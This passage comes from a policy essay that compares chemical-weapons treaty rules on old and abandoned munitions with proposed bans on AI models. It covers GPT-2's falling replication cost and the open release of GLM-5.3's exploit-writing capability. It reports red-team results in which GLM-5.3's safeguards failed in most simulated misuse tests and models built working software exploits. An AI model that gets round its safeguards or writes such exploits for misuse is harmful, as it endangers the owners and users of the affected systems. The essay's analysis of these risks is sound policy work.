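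The group was less sure that nothing remained. Its account of the 1991 destruction relied heavily on one Iraqi scientist, Mahmud Firaj Bilal, who had supervised it. Iraq was also full of ordinary ammunition. The group estimated that its experts had seen only about a tenth of it and warned that a few large caches might still be undiscovered.

The group couldn't establish what had happened to the 550 shells either. Most of the officials it interviewed said the shells had burned by accident near Karbala, but the former head of Iraq's military industries said an elite guard unit still had them in early 2003. The group judged that the mustard in them would be highly toxic "even now".

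In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group recovered 53 old chemical munitions. Forty-one were rockets, most of them badly deteriorated. Two rockets had leaked and held a little liquid with traces of sarin and cyclosarin, and the group thought they would have had little or no effect if insurgents had used them. Eleven of the munitions were artillery shells, some with traces of mustard.

The remaining munition was an experimental binary shell, which insurgents had turned into a roadside bomb. It contained sarin at a concentration of 40%, even though Iraq had tested shells of this type in the late 1980s. Its two components had probably stayed separate until the explosion mixed some of them, so the sarin was new. The bomb was a poor weapon because the components had too little time to mix and spread. But an inspector who knew only that the shell was old and designed for sarin would have assumed that its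 contents had decayed.

In June 2006 Pete Hoekstra, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, announced that coalition forces had found about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin since 2003. An intelligence official told reporters that the find had little bearing on the search for Iraqi weapons, which had concentrated on those made after 1991. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Hoekstra wrote to the Director of National Intelligence to complain that the official had misstated the search team's mission. The find showed that Iraq's accounts were incomplete, but it didn't support the claim that Iraq had restarted production, because the munitions dated from the 1980s.

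Colonel John Chu, whose Army intelligence centre had studied the munitions, told Congress that they were too corroded to use as intended. But he warned that any agent left inside was toxic and could kill after long enough exposure, according to *Munitions Found in Iraq Meet WMD Criteria, Official Says* (2006). Lieutenant General Michael Maples, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, added that insurgents might transfer the agent to another container. Chu's warning makes sense for someone handling a leaking shell, but it is too sweeping as a guide to what an army or a terrorist group could do with the shell, because that depends on how much agent remains and whether anyone can spread it.

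The people most at risk were those who came across the munitions by accident. StrategyPage's *Why Iraq WMD Finds Were Kept Secret* (2006) mentions two soldiers who were exposed to sarin from a roadside bomb in May 2004 and recovered. C. J. Chivers gave the fullest account in the *New York Times* in October 2014, reporting that 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers had been exposed to nerve or mustard agents after 2003. By his count, American troops had reported finding roughly 5,000 chemical munitions, about ten times the number made public in 2006. These were remnants of the old programme, and many, like the American M55 rockets, were useless to an army but still unsafe to handle.

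### An undeclared copy of a model

Suppose a ban required companies to delete certain AI models, and 12 years later inspectors suspected one company of keeping a copy of the weights. The company might say, as Iraq said of its shells, that anything so old must be useless. In the formula above, this is a claim about s, the chance that the missing item still works. For Iraqi sarin, s fell close to zero within a few years. For the mustard shells, it stayed high, as inspectors discovered when they drilled into some. For weights that somebody looks after, s is practically 100% at any age.

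UNMOVIC's *Past storage, handling and deployment of chemical and biological munitions by Iraq* (2004) lists what determines the condition of an old munition: its model, the agent, the dates of production and filling, and how its owner stored it. An inspector who knows these can make a reasonable guess about a shell's condition without seeing it. An inspector can also use the date of an AI model's weights to estimate what the model could do when it was new, and a correct copy can still do exactly that.

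Copies also fail in a different way from munitions. Iraq's sarin rockets contained similar impure agent, so they tended to go bad together, and a few samples said a good deal about the rest. Disks in separate places fail more or less independently. Suppose the company keeps three copies and never checks them, and that each disk has a 5% chance of failing in any year. The chance that a given disk lasts 12 years is 0.95^12, or about 54%. The chance that at least one of the three does is:

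1 − (1 − 0.54)^3 ≈ 90%

One is enough to replace the others, and with routine maintenance the chance would be close to 100%.

An inspector can learn something from the age of a single disk forgotten in a cupboard, the nearest equivalent of the shells Iraq abandoned at its depots. But a company that hides a model on purpose has every reason to look after it, and inspectors would have to assume that it had done so.

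That leaves p, the chance that a copy of a model exists, and inspectors would have little physical evidence for estimating it. Iraq left wreckage when it secretly blew up its missile warheads, and UNSCOM dug up the remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 special warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD*. A company could show inspectors a smashed disk, but that wouldn't prove that it had no other copies.

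When UNSCOM found 14 of Iraq's missing mustard shells in 1997, there were 14 fewer left to find. By contrast, inspectors who found a hidden copy of a banned model would know that the company had lied, but they still wouldn't know how many other copies there were.

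## How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats old munitions

The CWC makes some allowance for weapons made before 1946. Iraq claimed that its missing mustard shells were too old to matter, but they would not have qualified because Iraq made them decades after that cut-off.

Article II, in the OPCW's text, defines two kinds of old chemical weapon. The first is any chemical weapon produced before 1925, whatever its condition. The second covers weapons produced between 1925 and 1946, but only if they have deteriorated so far that they "can no longer be used as chemical weapons". A member's duties therefore depend on both date and condition:

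| When made | Condition | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1925 | Any | Dispose of it as toxic waste |
| 1925 to 1946 | No longer usable | Destroy it, possibly on a relaxed timetable |
| 1925 to 1946 | Still usable | Destroy it under the ordinary rules |
| After 1946 | Any | Destroy it under the ordinary rules |

These dates are fixed, so a weapon doesn't become legally "old" as it ages. The youngest pre-1925 shells were about 73 years old when the treaty took effect in 1997. A shell made in 1950 is now 76 but still gets no allowance. The American M55 rockets got none either, no matter how badly they leaked.

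### Who declares, who inspects and what is lighter

The detailed rules are in Part IV(B) of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. A state that has old chemical weapons on its territory must report them within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and any it finds later within 180 days. It gives their location, type, quantity and present condition as far as it can. The OPCW's staff then inspect the weapons to check that they meet the definition.

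Inspectors only have to establish the date of a shell from 1917, but for one from 1937 they also have to judge whether anyone could still use it as a weapon. The annex leaves the criteria for that judgment to guidelines that the conference of member states was to approve. But it makes usability a matter for inspection, so a state can't settle the question just by announcing that its weapons have decayed.

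The duties are lightest for weapons made before 1925, which the state disposes of under its own waste laws while telling the OPCW what it is doing. Unusable weapons made from 1925 to 1946 fall under the same destruction rules as modern ones, but the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, can change the deadline and order of destruction. The state must propose specific changes and explain them, and the Council must find that they pose no risk to the treaty's "object and purpose".

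These rules do not let a state keep an old chemical weapon as a weapon. Even the oldest shells count as toxic waste, because an unusable shell may still be dangerous.

The OPCW (2025) reported that 19 states had declared 157,445 old chemical weapons by the end of 2024 and had destroyed about 78% of them, leaving roughly 35,000. The OPCW carried out six inspections of old chemical weapons that year, which took only 58 of its 3,530 inspector-days.

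### Japan's abandoned munitions in China

The treaty is much stricter about weapons that a state left in another country. Article II classes any chemical weapon, including an old one, as abandoned if a state left it on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without the host state's consent.

The host state and the state that abandoned the weapons must both declare what they know about them. The OPCW inspects the weapons and, if necessary, works out which state left them there. Under Part IV(B), the abandoning state must then provide all the money, expertise and facilities needed to destroy them, while the host state provides "appropriate cooperation". If nobody can identify the abandoning state, or if it hasn't joined the treaty, the host can ask the OPCW and other members for help.

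The Executive Council can also relax the destruction rules for abandoned weapons, or in exceptional cases suspend them, if the weapons date from 1925 to 1946 and no longer work. Only the host state can request this, either alone or together with the state that left the weapons. Japan therefore cannot, on its own, ask for its duties in China to be relaxed because the weapons have decayed.

Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical munitions in China during the Second World War. The figures in the first two rows below come from the OPCW's 2025 report and the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Those in the third row come from a *Statement* to the same meeting by Japan's ambassador, Michii (2026).

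| Date | Items declared | Items destroyed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 153,665 | 118,620 | 35,045 |
| 31 January 2026 | 174,417 | 149,378 | 25,039 |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 |

Crews destroyed more than 30,000 items in these 14 months, but Japan declared almost as many new ones, so the backlog barely shrank. The declared total may also be far from complete. The OPCW (2017) cited an estimate of 330,000 items buried at one site, Haerbaling in Jilin Province, in addition to about 56,000 already found across China. If that estimate is right, about 200,000 would still be buried at Haerbaling even if every item declared since then came from there.

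The treaty originally gave Japan until 2007 to destroy the chemical munitions it had abandoned in China, with a possible extension of five years. According to the Chinese delegation, cited in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Japan has missed four deadlines and is in danger of missing a fifth in 2027. The delegation also said Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% in 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the current plan requires Japan to destroy, by the end of 2027, the munitions in and around Haerbaling that were recorded with the OPCW by the end of 2022. The plan also required Japan to do its best to finish digging at several other sites, including Mudanjiang, by the end of 2025. The Chinese edition of the Global Times (2026) reported in September that the work at Mudanjiang was still unfinished.

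These accounts of Japan's conduct come from the Chinese government and state media, which blame the delays on a lack of political will. That may be part of the explanation, but the figures also suggest a practical one, since crews keep finding munitions almost as fast as they destroy them. China says Japan could speed up the work by giving better information about where its forces buried the weapons.

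Decay hasn't made the work easier. Most of the shells have rusted, and the Chinese edition of the Global Times reports that leaks have polluted soil and water with arsenic. Arsenic is an element, so it remains after the poison that contained it breaks down. In May 2026 a shell leaked toxic gas and injured two Japanese workers in Jilin, according to Washinmura's *Two Japanese Injured Handling Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (2026). The English-language Global Times reports in *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026) that more than 2,000 people have been poisoned, injured or killed since the war.

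As in Iraq, the argument that old weapons are harmless has come up here. *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry criticised Japanese right-wingers for saying that the munitions had become harmless over time. The injuries in Jilin six months earlier are evidence against that claim.

In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Tens of thousands of abandoned Japanese munitions were still awaiting destruction, but the OPCW counts abandoned weapons separately. Fernando Arias, then its director-general, told the Executive Council in March 2026 that nobody should say the destruction period was over until crews had recovered and destroyed all of them.

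### Weapons dumped at sea

The broadest exemption in the *Chemical Weapons Convention* depends on where and when a weapon was dumped or buried, not on whether it still works. Under Articles III and IV, a state may choose not to declare or destroy chemical weapons that it dumped at sea before 1 January 1985, or those buried on its territory before 1 January 1977, as long as they stay buried.

Navies had been sinking unwanted chemical weapons for decades. After the Second World War the Allies dumped captured German munitions in the Baltic, and fishermen there have since hauled up lumps of mustard agent in their nets. In the late 1960s and 1970 the US Army sealed thousands of M55 rockets in concrete and sank them in the Atlantic.

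The M55 shows how little the exemption depends on the weapon itself. Two rockets could have come from the same factory in the same year with the same filling. The United States could leave one on the seabed if the Army had sunk it in 1970, but had to destroy the other under international inspection if the Army had kept it in Kentucky, at a cost of millions of dollars per ton of agent. The stored rocket wasn't necessarily more toxic, but soldiers or thieves could have reached it much more easily.

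The exemption was probably a concession to what was feasible. Nobody knew exactly where all the dumped munitions were, and raising corroded shells from the seabed could release more poison than leaving them there. Fewer states might have joined a treaty that required them to recover the munitions. But the munitions remain a hazard, and the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to deal with them.

### An exemption for old AI models

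A ban on AI models above a certain capability level could include a similar clause for old models. The clause could copy the CWC's deterioration test or its date test, or it could use a test that the CWC doesn't contain and exempt any model that is far less capable than newer ones.

The deterioration test couldn't be applied to intact model weights, because they don't deteriorate. Even a broken file is poor evidence that its owner can't run the model, whereas rust in a shell is good evidence that nobody can fire it.

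The CWC gives some leeway to weapons that are no longer usable. A shell from the 1930s may be useless to an army and still poison the farmer who ploughs it up. An old AI model on a forgotten disk doesn't harm whoever finds it, but it can still be used, so the reason for that leeway doesn't apply to it.

The closest workable substitute would be to test an old model against its present-day targets. If the worry is that a model can find security flaws, a regulator could run it on the software people use now and exempt it if it no longer finds anything serious. This would at least measure danger. But the next software update could introduce flaws that the model can find, and a test on fully updated systems would miss the risk to organisations that install updates late. Inspectors can judge a corroded shell once because it doesn't recover, whereas the regulator would have to keep repeating the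 test and recall the model if it ever found serious flaws again, which would be impossible with an open-weight model.

A test of relative standing would be easier to run, but it would measure the wrong thing. Say the law prohibits models that score 150 or more on some common scale, except for those at least 20 points behind the frontier. The frontier is now at 155 and rises by 15 points a year. A model that scores exactly 150 becomes exempt when

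155 + 15t − 150 ≥ 20, so t ≥ 1

After one year the law would permit the model, even though it still scored 150 and could do everything that led the drafters to prohibit it. A year later the law would also permit a model that scored 165. In effect, the ban would apply only to models within 20 points of the frontier, and the prohibited level would rise by 15 points a year without anyone deciding that the higher level was safe.

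The CWC does not exempt an old weapon because deadlier ones exist. Nerve agents are far deadlier than mustard, but a state still can't keep a working mustard shell from 1940. The relative test, which exempts an old AI model once newer ones surpass it, is also awkward because those newer models are above the prohibited level. Either some developers have a licence to train them, or the exemption depends on other people breaking the law.

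The best argument for the relative test, from Tse and colleagues, is that a model adds little risk if people can already get something as good elsewhere. But the position of the frontier is a poor guide to what people can get. A closed model available only to a few chosen partners may raise the frontier by 20 points without giving anyone else a substitute for the old model. A better clause would exempt a model only when an equally capable one was freely available, as an American export rule of January 2025 roughly did for model weights. Even then, the regulator would be conceding that the capability had spread without finding it safe.

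The remaining test, based on date, would be by far the easiest to apply. When a developer finishes a model, it can deposit a short numerical fingerprint of the weights with a regulator. Years later, an inspector can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file is the same. For open-weight models, public copies would usually establish the date.

But an inspector can learn less from a model's date than from a shell's. A shell that has spent 70 years in wet soil is very likely ruined, so the CWC uses the date of manufacture as a rough stand-in for decay. For weapons made between 1925 and 1946, the drafters didn't rely on the date alone and added the usability test. A model's date is at best a stand-in for how capable models were at the time. If any model from before the cut-off reached the prohibited level, the clause would protect models that the ban was meant to remove. If none did,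 it would exempt nothing that the ban covered, though it would save regulators from testing hundreds of harmless models.

The clause would also need to define what counts as the same model, because a company could give exempt 2023 weights new post-training in 2027 and make them much more capable. The drafters could exempt only the exact file and date any altered version from its latest training. They would still have to accept that better tools or more computation at the time of use might push the unaltered file over the ban's threshold.

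Exempting AI models by date raises a further problem that old shells do not. The stock of pre-1925 weapons can only shrink, but the owner of an exempt model can make unlimited copies, and other developers can train new models that are just as capable. A date clause would forbid those developers to train such models while letting the original owner keep its own, and breaking the rule would become cheaper each year.

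## GPT-2: the falling cost of re-creating a withheld model

A rule against training certain models gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and GPT-2 gives an idea of how fast this can happen. The American company OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared abuse. Seven years later, someone with the right skills could spend $73 on rented chips and train a model that did slightly better than that version on a standard set of tests.

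### Withheld, copied and released

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could write a page or more of coherent text, although it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the data.

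OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give everyone else time to discuss what such models might do. It was trying to gain adaptation time, the period in which defenders can prepare before a capability becomes widely available.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The February model had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. OpenAI also shared the largest model privately with researchers who studied misuse and detection. One reason it gave for the May release was that many others could already train a model as good.

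By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times that size. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and, like OpenAI, gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google supplied the cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

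OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the August model 6.72 and the May model 6.07. OpenAI treated the small gain over the August model as a reason to release, but most of the increase since May had come with the August model, which was already public. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of slow build-up.

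### From $43,000 to $73

The usual estimate of what GPT-2 originally cost to train doesn't come from OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company who later led AI at Tesla, took it from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on the website Hugging Face. It assumes that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for a week, at $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

The hourly price is better documented than the number of hours. 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the same $256 an hour for the whole set but treats the length of the run as unknown. The students' estimate of $50,000 suggests $43,000 is roughly right.

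Karpathy has since re-created GPT-2 several times, each time on a rented computer with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Date | Hours | Price per hour | Cost | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (original) | 168 | $256 | $43,008 | |
| July 2024 | 24 | $28 | $672 | Same size and basic design |
| October 2025 | about 12 | $24 | about $290 | Slightly better performance |
| January 2026 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 | Higher score on 22 benchmarks |
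| March 2026 | 1.65 | $24 | $40 | Higher score on the same benchmarks |

The October figure comes from Willison's *nanochat* (2025), named after Karpathy's project for training small chatbots cheaply. The March time comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, and the cost assumes that the rental price hadn't changed since January.

These runs didn't all have to pass the same test. The Brown students compared perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and got results similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. In 2024 Karpathy trained a model of the same size on newer data. 3DTested's report compares the prices but gives no test scores, so it is weaker evidence that the two models were equally capable. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) sets a clearer target for the January 2026 run. The model had to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines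 22 benchmarks, and it reached 0.2585.

However, CORE doesn't measure how well a model writes convincing propaganda, which is what OpenAI was afraid of, so a model could beat GPT-2 on CORE and still be worse at it. CORE includes many exam-style questions, and Karpathy trained on educational web pages, which probably helps more with exams than with fake news.

With that caveat, the average yearly fall between 2019 and January 2026 is easy to compute:

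$43,008 / $73 ≈ 589

589^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

The cost of re-creating GPT-2 fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, halving roughly every nine months. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy giving the same rate.

The cost fell faster towards the end. Between February 2019 and July 2024 it fell 64-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. Over the next year and a half it fell another ninefold, or about 4.2-fold a year. Some of this acceleration may only reflect a change in Karpathy's goals. His 2024 project was a simple implementation of GPT-2's training in the programming language C, whereas nanochat has a public leaderboard for training a GPT-2-level model as quickly as possible.

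Each of these prices covers one successful run. In a 2024 forum thread that furrypony2718 started about Karpathy's work on GPT-2, a commenter pointed out that Karpathy had valued his own time at zero. The commenter guessed that OpenAI had spent at least ten times as much on staff as on computation. OpenAI also had to find out what worked. furrypony2718 replied that the point was to show a technology's eventual cost rather than the cost of first developing it. The eventual cost matters more for a ban, because newcomers can start from the published method instead of repeating the original research.

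Re-creating a model takes skill even when the method is known. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt under way by June 2019, describes a series of undocumented problems with Google's chips that its author had to solve by trial and error. Karpathy's code is public and runs from a script, so re-creating GPT-2 now takes less of that labour too.

### Better chips or better methods?

Karpathy credits the savings to better chips, software, training methods and data. His 2024 and January 2026 runs make it possible to separate the chips from the rest, because he used the same type of machine both times:

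Reduction in training time: 24 / 3.04 ≈ 7.9

Reduction in hourly price: $28 / $24 ≈ 1.2

Multiplying the two gives the ninefold fall in cost, nearly all of which came from using the same chips more efficiently. In March 2026, nanochat contributors cut the record time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 just by switching to a different dataset.

Other people have found similar savings in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model of the GPT-2 type to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text. Twenty-one successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 by May 2025. The evaluation group METR (2026) considers such contests useful evidence about AI research, especially when the task resembles the real work of developers. METR also mentions that "autoresearch", in which AI agents try changes by themselves, has sped up nanochat. The last two nanochat records in RepoPilot's summary came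 from autoresearch. Newer models are therefore helping to make older ones cheaper to re-create, even without distillation.

Chips mattered more over the full seven years. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the computation a dollar buys on chips used for machine learning has doubled about every two years. If that trend held from 2019 to 2026, better chips would account for an 11-fold saving (2^3.5), leaving a 52-fold saving, or about 1.8-fold a year, for everything else.

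This is slower than general estimates of progress in training methods. If methods had improved 2.1-fold a year, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates, a GPT-2 run would have cost about $21 by January 2026. At the better-known rate of 2.8-fold, it would have cost about $3. Even the 3.8-fold yearly gain between Karpathy's two runs is near the bottom of the 3- to 60-fold range that Barnett cites.

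The difference may arise because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, while most of the gains in that estimate come from techniques suited to large training runs. But the hardware trend is an average from 2006 to 2021, and rental prices depend on supply and demand as well as on the chips, so the split could be very inaccurate.

Other examples suggest that 2.5-fold a year is a relatively slow fall in the total cost. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2, for a tenth of the original cost, which works out at 3.2-fold a year.

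### Wider access and better performance

Pilz and colleagues describe the whole process with one equation:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money someone spends on computation for training. The function f_h converts the money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Better chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a.

Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets everyone get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the amount of data that training requires.

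Suppose, based on GPT-2's price history, that training costs fall 2.5-fold a year and that three groups have fixed budgets of $43,000, $1,000 and $100. The first could train GPT-2 in 2019. The second would have to wait about four years, and the third between six and seven. By January 2026, the third group could train GPT-2, but the first group's $43,000 would pay for a run equivalent to 589 times GPT-2's, assuming the savings carried over to larger models.

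The richest developers should therefore encounter most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues think governments can use this lead by watching the largest developers closely and preparing defences before a dangerous capability spreads. Those developers' newer models might help, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But a better model doesn't always make a better defence, since a somewhat weaker model might design a poison for which even a very capable one can't find a cure. Tucker and colleagues likewise conclude that wider access could increase or reduce misuse, depending partly on how quickly people adopt defences.

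The leaders' advantage can also disappear if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is little left to gain and everyone else can catch up. If a dangerous capability has such a ceiling, defenders can't count on having a better model than the attackers.

Pilz and colleagues later relax three assumptions of the basic model, including that budgets stay the same and that everyone benefits from new methods at the same time. Spending on AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest developers, which widened their lead without making old capabilities any harder to reach. Access to new methods has also been uneven. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy slows newcomers, although methods still spread through leaks,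 staff who change jobs, and independent discovery.

The third assumption, that people can use only the models they train themselves, matters most for a ban. When a developer releases a model's weights, the cost of getting its capability immediately drops to that of a download and a machine to run it.

### What fits on a home computer

A home computer can run much better models than it can train. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Small open models had improved quickly, and their users didn't need to wait for training costs to fall because someone else had already paid for the training. The estimate is based on general benchmarks, so the lag may differ in a particular field such as cyber security.

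Training at home is further behind, but it's no longer unrealistic. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) describes training a model on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. After just over 48 hours, the model was almost as good as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had considered safe to release in February 2019. That version has about a twelfth as many parameters as the one OpenAI withheld.

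Karpathy's January 2026 run used about 24 hours of H100 time, so a single H100 could train the model in roughly a day. An H100 cost about $40,000 in 2024, according to 3DTested, but a single run doesn't require buying one. GPT-2 is therefore close to being trainable on a single consumer graphics card, which is the situation Barnett fears for dangerous models, though GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous.

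### The harms that mostly didn't come

OpenAI had some reason to worry. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of its partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could generate propaganda for each. In an earlier study at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had picked out the better samples. But showing that a model can produce propaganda doesn't show that anyone uses it for that, or that the propaganda works. By November 2019 OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of misuse, though it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

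Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, looked back on it in 2024. In the passages Willison (2024) quotes, he concluded that people can foresee the kinds of harm a technology will do but are bad at predicting when they will happen and how severe they will be. Clark had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but he now warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because governments seldom give back power once they have it.

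GPT-2's history shows how quickly a capability can spread, but gives very little indication of how dangerous the next withheld model will be. A regulator that had banned GPT-2's level of capability in 2019 would now be trying to stop students from doing a $40 exercise, with little benefit to anyone. A truly dangerous capability could become just as cheap to re-create, and the regulator would then have a much better reason to keep enforcing the ban.

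The delay also may not have given defenders what they needed. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered the staged release and research partnerships worth repeating because they had helped it understand possible misuse. But OpenAI's researchers thought a detector for machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate, and the one they published in November was about 95% accurate.

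A detector that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on machine-written and human-written posts. It correctly flags 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so more than four out of five flags are wrong. After nine months, the defenders knew more about the problem but still had no reliable defence, though with GPT-2 this did little harm.

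### Why deleting the weights wouldn't have helped

If OpenAI had erased every copy of the large GPT-2 in February 2019, the Brown students could still have re-created it, because they never had the weights. They worked from OpenAI's paper, Grover's code, a list of Reddit links and the text-encoding program that OpenAI had released with the smaller models. They tried several times to contact the GPT-2 team about details, without success, but were able to complete the replication anyway.

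They also didn't have to wait for prices to fall. Their run came only six months later and would have cost slightly more than the estimate for OpenAI's. A university group with a sympathetic cloud provider could already manage a $50,000 run. The later fall in price mattered because it let people with no grant, sponsor or laboratory do the same.

OpenAI might have delayed the students more by keeping its methods secret. Today's leading developers publish far less, so a newcomer copying one of their models would have a harder start than the students did. But other groups were doing similar work in 2019, and secrecy would have done little to stop Nvidia, which already knew how to train a bigger model.

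Governments could also have tried to control the computation needed to train GPT-2. In 2019 they would have had to notice a week's use of 32 TPUs, and by March 2026 the rental of one eight-chip computer for less than two hours.

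## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a restricted capability becomes downloadable

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared abuses, most of which never happened. In April 2026 another American developer, Anthropic, withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. This dangerous ability was much easier to demonstrate than the abuses OpenAI had feared. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that did almost as well in one of Anthropic's tests.

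### From April to August 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't put it on sale, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Instead, it gave chosen defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic offered them $100 million worth of free use. They were supposed to find and fix flaws in their own code before Mythos Preview or a similar model became widely available.

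An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear leap in writing exploits. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, turned a set of already patched Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed, because earlier models were already good at it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched.

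On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but no better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.6. It had therefore not yet matched Mythos Preview's large gain in cyber ability. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

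Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners could use the model during that time. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. It then released the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

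By then Anthropic had already superseded its restricted model, Mythos Preview, with Mythos 5, which was released on 9 June and was modestly better at cyber tasks. Mythos Preview was therefore obsolete after nine weeks, but a similar capability took about 20 weeks to reach the public. During the 11 weeks in between, almost nobody outside Glasswing had anything as good as the obsolete model.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

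On 29 September Anthropic warned that attackers now had access to the kind of model it had tried to keep from them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Its safeguards failed in 64 to 100% of the simulated misuse tests, while those on Anthropic's Claude models held. Fasano and colleagues thought GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they accepted that defenders would benefit too.

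In one comparison, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. These figures come from Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the web host Donweb. The success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points, so chance alone could easily explain the gap. If several attempts were at the same flaw, the uncertainty is larger still.

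Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial reason to warn people about open ones, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits.

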